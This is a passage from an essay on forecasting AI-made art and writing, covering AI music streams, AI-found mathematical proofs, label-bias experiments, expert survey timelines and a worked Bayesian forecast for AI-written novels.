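The fraud usually consists of software that plays a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If 85 per cent of AI music streams are still fraudulent, people's listening to AI music accounts for between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. But Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and its own playlists, so these figures may not predict how much people would listen to AI music on a service that promoted it.

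Many people have AI songs in their music libraries without knowing it. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74 per cent of people who stream music thought that their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent brought at least one such track with them. But if a typical library holds 500 songs and the AI tracks are spread evenly, they could reach that many people while making up less than 0.2 per cent of all the songs in those libraries.

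A few AI-made songs have become hits. A song by Breaking Rust, an entirely AI-made act, topped an American country download chart in November 2025, DW reports. Downloads bring in about 2 per cent of American record revenue, so a song doesn't need many buyers to lead such a chart.

Long before generative AI, Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that programs would one day write beautiful music, but only after they had emotions as complex as ours. According to Scientific American, in 1997 a pianist played an audience one piece by Bach and one by the composer David Cope's software, and the audience thought the software's piece was the Bach.

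Language models changed Hofstadter's mind about much more than music. In the 2023 interview about his shaken beliefs, he also said he expected machines to eclipse people soon. But that same summer he published an essay in The Atlantic about GPT-4's imitation of his prose, which he thought was nothing like him.

### Proofs that nobody had written

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", because they string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Other critics have since used the phrase for a different claim, that a model can only rearrange what it has read. That is hard to check in art, because people disagree about how different a story has to be to count as new. Mathematics is a better test, because a proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training data.

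On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. For many problems that are too hard to solve exactly in a reasonable time, a standard technique gives a fairly good approximate answer. The conjecture implies that finding even a slightly better one is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems computer scientists study. Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper that evening. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

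Proofs in this field often depend on a code, a way of writing information with enough repetition that a checker can detect cheating by reading only a few symbols. Researchers had two well-known candidates, the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI had used neither and had invented "a completely new bizarre code", built recursively, which she called "alien craziness". She still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist.

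Moshkovitz was well placed to recognise a borrowed idea, but this was a first impression, formed within hours, when hardly anyone had understood the proof. A program had checked the proof line by line in the formal language Lean, though, so the only doubt is how new the construction is.

Other results in the same batch support the same conclusion. One speeds up the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers) using what Aaronson calls "a completely different approach" from the one behind earlier records. Another answers a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. Most researchers expected the opposite answer, which a program that only repeated expert opinion would have given.

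Some researchers were already acting as if machines could produce original work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours that an AI proof was coming. Six weeks later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson reported it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and had to add a note for readers who didn't realize he was using "stochastic parrots" ironically.

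These proofs refute the claim that language models can't produce anything new. They are weaker evidence about art, because there is no equivalent of a proof checker for a novel. In mathematics, a system can try thousands of strange ideas and keep the one that passes the checker, much as AlphaZero could try strange moves and keep the ones that won. People also posed the problems, so the proofs don't show whether AI can find questions worth asking.

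The construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems original, but the paper is also the best recent evidence for critics of AI prose. Moshkovitz found it "so horribly written" that she could not read it without help from another AI. It relied on earlier results without explaining why they applied, gave irrelevant citations, and scattered the parts of a single claim across many pages.

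*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson 2026), written three weeks before the October results, criticises sceptics who respond to each success by saying that nobody ever doubted it, then name another feat that would impress them. The complaint is fair when it is about people who did once doubt it. But a critic who has lost one argument may still be right about the next, and enthusiasts can be too quick to claim success, as Alexander was when he declared victory in September 2022.

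### What a label does

The tests above hid who had made each work. Other experiments keep the work the same and change only the label. In 2023 Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures and labelled a random selection of them as human-made. People liked the pictures with the human label more and thought them more beautiful, more profound and worth more money. Raj, Berg and Seamans later ran 16 such experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 people. Ratings were about 6 per cent lower on average when people believed that AI had been involved.

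*Know Your Author* (2026) seems to contradict this. Readers gave two short stories an average rating of 4.72 when they were labelled as written by a person, 4.52 when labelled as written by AI, and 4.37 when unlabelled. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only about 250 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the three groups were about equal in size, the results are compatible with anything from a penalty of 0.6 points for the AI label to a bonus of 0.2. That range easily includes a 6 per cent penalty, which would be about 0.3 points.

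Liking a work also seems to affect who people think made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) examined a test with 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and another with ten poems, half of them AI-written. People who loved an AI-made work tended to think a person had made it. This complicates every test that asks people to identify AI work, because an answer of "AI" may partly reflect dislike. Alexander ran the picture test on his blog in 2024, and the typical score was about 60 per cent.

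A 6 per cent penalty would not ruin a product that costs almost nothing to make, but exclusion is a much bigger obstacle. In April 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, said that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination. Since then the Academy and the Cannes film festival have adopted rules that exclude AI-made work regardless of its quality. Herbert Simon allowed for this kind of rule in his forecast about chess.

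An awards jury has fewer ways to catch a cheat than chess organizers, who can search a player for a hidden phone. If fine-tuned prose gets past a good detector 97 per cent of the time, a ban on AI-written scripts depends mainly on writers telling the truth. Most of the new Deezer subscribers with AI songs in their libraries probably did not know the songs were AI-generated, so they could not have acted on a preference for human music.

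### Refuted, standing or untestable

The table sorts the objections by how well they seem to have held up by the end of 2026. It leaves out machine translation, where objections have fared about as badly as those to AI pictures.

| Objection | Made in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Picture generators can't combine parts as described without something close to human intelligence (Vitor) | 2022 | Refuted on the agreed test |
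| Failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 (Marcus) | 2025 | Standing until the deadline |
| AI prose is bland (Chiang) | 2024 | Standing for prompted text and expert readers; refuted for fine-tuned short passages |
| AI makes culture more uniform (Farrell) | 2024 | Standing, on early evidence |
| Programs need emotions to write beautiful music (Hofstadter) | 1979 | Refuted if blind listeners are the judges and the programs feel nothing |
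| Language models can only rearrange what they have read | since 2021 | Refuted in mathematics; untestable if every new idea counts as a rearrangement |
| A chatbot does not use language, because it intends nothing (Chiang) | 2024 | Untestable as worded |

An untestable objection can still be right. Chiang's point about intention is a view about what language is, and many people who love books share it. But it doesn't help predict adoption, because it is compatible with a future in which nobody reads AI fiction and with one in which hardly anybody reads anything else.

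Most of these objections also include no prediction about adoption. Chiang came closest when he wrote that companies would not build tools that demand real effort from an artist, which one could check by looking at the tools companies sell.

The largest untested claim is about length. A novelist has to remember what a character wanted two hundred pages ago, and nobody can judge that from 450 words. A publisher could settle much of the argument by commissioning ten novels from experienced writers and generating ten with current AI systems, with the same editors and the same time to revise. It could then send the books to several hundred readers without saying which were AI-generated, and record how many readers finished each one.

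## How can a forecaster use this record?

When critics object that a new technology isn't good enough, a forecaster can estimate the probability that it will match the old one's quality by a given date and the probability that it will take a given share of the market. The record provides a base rate for the first and some guidance on the second. The forecaster must use judgement for the rest, but putting numbers on those judgements shows which of them matter most.

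The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the objection into its four claims (a difference exists, people perceive it, it will last, it will prevent adoption) and find out which are already settled.
2. Fix a measure, a market and a date for each claim that is still open.
3. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate.
4. Raise or lower that rate for features that are more common among gaps that closed than among gaps that lasted.
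5. Estimate adoption twice, once supposing that the newcomer reaches parity and once supposing that it does not, then combine the two.

### A worked example: AI-written novels

Suppose a critic says that AI-written novels lack an author's voice and that readers therefore won't buy them. Blind tests have partly settled the first two claims for short passages, but whole novels remain largely untested.

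The critic's other two claims become forecasts:

- **Quality:** By the end of 2031, several hundred regular fiction buyers in a blind test will finish AI-written novels as often as novels by experienced professionals, and rate them as highly.
- **Adoption:** In 2031, AI-written novels will account for at least 10 per cent of what American consumers spend on new novels.

A novel counts as AI-written if software generated most of its sentences, even if a person edited them. The judges are regular buyers rather than critics because the second forecast depends on buyers' spending.

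The adoption forecast would be hard to check. Publishers' statistics omit self-published e-books, where cheap AI fiction would probably appear first. Some authors would hide their use of AI, and detection software can miss prose written by fine-tuned models. The forecaster should therefore name someone in advance to judge the result, such as an auditor who samples novels in proportion to their sales and asks to see the drafts.

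Sood and Tellis's count of 6 inferior newcomers that overtook and 11 that did not gives starting odds of 6 to 11, or 35 per cent. Now suppose that the new case has a feature found in 80 per cent of the gaps that closed and 30 per cent of those that lasted. A plausible candidate is that developers can measure the missing quality cheaply and often. On average, 4.8 of the 6 successes would have the feature, and so would 3.3 of the 11 failures. The chance that a gap with this feature closes is

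4.8 / (4.8 + 3.3) = 59%

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose also that a newcomer takes the stated market share in 60 per cent of cases where the gap closes and in 20 per cent of cases where it lasts. The adoption forecast is then

(59% × 60%) + (41% × 20%) = 44%

Only the 6 and the 11 come from data. The 80, 30, 60 and 20 per cent are assumptions. The study loosely supports the last two, because the newcomers that caught up usually produced a new market leader and the others never did. But producing a market leader over several decades is different from taking a tenth of a market in five years. The 20 per cent is above zero because machine translation and the Hammond organ found many users while they were still clearly worse.

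The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance the gap closes | Adoption forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 44% |
| Starting rate of 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Starting rate of 55% | 77% | 51% |
| Feature in 60% of closed gaps and 40% of lasting ones | 45% | 38% |
| Feature absent from the new case | 13% | 25% |
| Only half of the gaps that close do so by 2031 | 30% | 32% |
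| Adoption in 80% and 40% of cases | 59% | 64% |
| Adoption in 30% and 5% of cases | 59% | 20% |

With the original adoption figures, the forecast falls between 20 and 60 per cent, however the argument about quality is settled. Changing the adoption figures alone can move it from 20 to 64 per cent. Most public argument about AI fiction is about quality, but someone trying to predict sales would learn more by studying how people choose novels.

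The row about timing corrects a fault in the simple calculation. Sood and Tellis's 35 per cent is the chance of overtaking at some point in a record several decades long, so a forecast for 2031 needs a lower number unless AI is improving much faster than those technologies did.

It is also unclear whether the feature is present. Developers can test short passages with many readers in a day, but a novel takes each reader many hours, and its faults may not appear until the last chapter. A forecaster who thinks the feature is as likely to be absent as present should average 59 and 13 per cent. This gives 36 per cent, almost the same as the starting rate.

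A forecaster who adds more features can easily count the same evidence twice. Qualities that developers can measure also tend to have been improving steadily. Someone who treats measurability and steady improvement as separate features, each with the same 80 and 30 per cent, would raise the estimated chance of closing to 80 per cent without having learned much more.

### What AI researchers expected

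A forecaster can also estimate the chance of parity by asking people who build AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would be able to do various tasks. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI could write a song good enough for the American Top 40 within 11.4 years, or by late 2027. They gave the same chance for a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list within 33 years, or by 2049.

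Later surveys predicted the bestseller much sooner, around 2038 in the 2022 survey and around 2030 in the 2023 one, according to The Decoder. In seven years, the expected wait had fallen from 33 years to about seven. Some of that drop was a response to ChatGPT, which appeared between the last two surveys. But the first forecast was probably too cautious, since the estimate moved 11 years earlier and then another eight.

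The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. That forecast could turn out about right. In the blind tests of 2025, listeners already had trouble picking out AI songs, though the human songs in those tests were by little-known independent musicians.

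These dates are less precise than they look. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that among 15 researchers in the 2016 survey, estimates of the time until an even chance of a bestseller ranged from 10 to 90 years, or from 2026 to 2106. A quarter of them said 12.5 years or less, and a quarter said 50 or more. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that combining such answers into one date also requires choosing which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to average the curves.

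The wording of a question also affects the forecast. The surveys asked half the researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. In 2023 the researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Answers to the first wording put an even chance 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording is more accurate, so they average the two results. A forecaster working alone can answer both versions and look for the reason if the answers conflict.

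The researchers also gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues consider the possibility that respondents may have thought about when employers would automate jobs, although the question told them, "Think feasibility, not adoption." If so, even researchers with written instructions had trouble separating quality from adoption.

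The bestseller question has a similar problem. It uses a sales list to judge whether a book is good enough, but sales depend on publicity and the author's name. The survey also counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, even if the laboratory chose not to. An AI novel could therefore meet the survey's standard without being published, and a poor one could reach the list because people were curious about it.

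Only about 15 per cent of the researchers who received the survey invitation took part, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The low response rate probably matters less here than the respondents' lack of relevant expertise, because people who publish on machine learning have no special knowledge of what novel readers want.

### Have forecasts about AI been too cautious?

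Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

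| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher in December 2024) | September 2026 |
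| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities much more than its use. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low by a factor of nearly three, although he had been more optimistic than most. The forecasts for work tasks and revenue were also too low, but by much less. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd counts that as correct.

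Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to slow partway back to the older trend. He had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. The same is often true of market share, so a forecaster should not dismiss a newcomer with only 2 per cent of sales if it had 1 per cent a year earlier.

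A different selection of forecasts gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by August 2026, and four of those had proved too optimistic. The four included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the predictions that, by 2025, AI would write 90 per cent of code and AI agents would join the workforce.

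The two results are compatible. Bold predictions from famous people attract attention because they are extreme, so they should fail more often than the estimates a panel gives on request. The subjects also differed: three of the four failures were about AI doing people's jobs, while Todd's largest misses were about test scores.

Even a scenario that many readers thought extreme underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI progressing to superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later revised that figure to about 75 per cent. But the scenario had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic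 was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

This record is a reason to put the chance of parity for novels by 2031 well above the table's 30 per cent. Respondents to the 2023 survey already gave an even chance of a bestseller-quality book by about 2030, and the dates in forecasts of that kind have tended to be too late. But none of Todd's measures covers writing, and progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in fiction.

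### Does AI belong in the reference class?

The technologies Sood and Tellis studied improved separately. Better arc lamps did not improve printers, and each technology needed enough buyers to pay for its own engineers. Work on making a language model follow long instructions or write better computer code can also improve its fiction, so AI fiction can improve even if nobody buys it. The incumbent is also different, because novelists are not improving by 10 per cent a year, while MRI scanners improved fast enough to keep ultrasound in a small part of the market. Both differences suggest that 35 per cent is too low a starting rate for AI.

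Some writers argue that AI is unlike every earlier technology. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the disagreement comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a person can do, but better. If it can, theahura considers it "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left for people. To teach AI a task, the post suggests paying people to record themselves doing it, then training the next model on the recordings.

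Even if AI becomes able to do everything, it doesn't follow that human jobs will disappear. Computers play chess far better than any person, but professional chess players still have audiences and prize money. An argument about what AI will be able to do can inform a forecast of its quality, but it doesn't settle what people will buy.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they call transformative, so "normal" here doesn't mean minor. If they are right, a forecaster can use the history of other technologies as a guide to AI, with the usual adjustments.

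Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether trials could be made faster, so they treat the delay as something institutions can change.

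This argument is weaker for novels than for medicine. Nobody has to approve a novel, and one person can publish a book online without a publisher. Organisations still have some control, because a retailer can leave AI books out of its recommendations, as Deezer does with AI music. But a company could reverse that decision quickly, whereas a clinical trial can't finish until researchers see whether patients get better.

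Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In one of their projects, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. A novel is open-ended, so this gap is the best reason not to apply Todd's results from mathematics to fiction. But fine-tuning on an author's books was enough to reverse the experts' verdict on short passages, even though no program could check whether a sentence was good. AI may therefore struggle with novels more because of their length and structure than because they have no right answer.

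The other important difference is that the incumbent is human. Many readers follow particular novelists, go to hear them speak and want to know what in a book came from the author's life, whereas buyers of computer memory didn't care who had designed it. This affects the adoption figures more than the chance of parity. Music is a discouraging precedent for AI novels, because people listen to few AI songs even though most can't reliably tell them from human ones. Translation is more encouraging, because most readers never know who translated a text.

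Novels probably fall somewhere between the two. Someone who reads four romances a week may care little who wrote them, while a reader of literary fiction often cares about the author as much as the book. The estimates of a 60 per cent chance of adoption after parity and a 20 per cent chance without it therefore both look too high if adoption means a tenth of all spending by 2031. The 30 and 5 per cent in the last row of the table seem more reasonable, though they are also guesses.

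### Revising the forecast

These arguments push the two forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose that the recent pace of AI raises the chance of parity by 2031 to 75 per cent, and that the value people place on human authorship lowers the adoption figures to 30 and 5 per cent. The chance that AI-written novels take a tenth of spending is then

(75% × 30%) + (25% × 5%) = 24%

So the critic in the example would probably be wrong about quality and right about sales, at least until 2031. A forecaster who gave a single probability that "AI novels will succeed" would hide this difference.

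One outcome cannot show whether 24 per cent was a good forecast. Forecasters therefore score many predictions together, often with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 24 per cent scores 0.06 if AI novels fall short of the mark and 0.58 if they reach it. A critic who says "never" scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, so a critic who says it often must be right nearly every time to score well.

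The forecaster can also revise the forecast before 2031. If AI-written novels had 1 per cent of spending in 2026, their share would need to grow by about 58 per cent a year to reach 10 per cent by 2031. That is possible, since the e-book share of American publishers' revenue grew by about 91 per cent a year between 2002 and 2011. If they had only 0.1 per cent, their share would need to grow by about 151 per cent a year, considerably faster than that of e-books. A share on course to grow from 1 to 10 per cent would be about 2.5 per cent in 2028. If an audit that year found less than 1 per cent, the forecaster should cut the 24 per cent forecast sharply, even if AI novels were winning blind tests.
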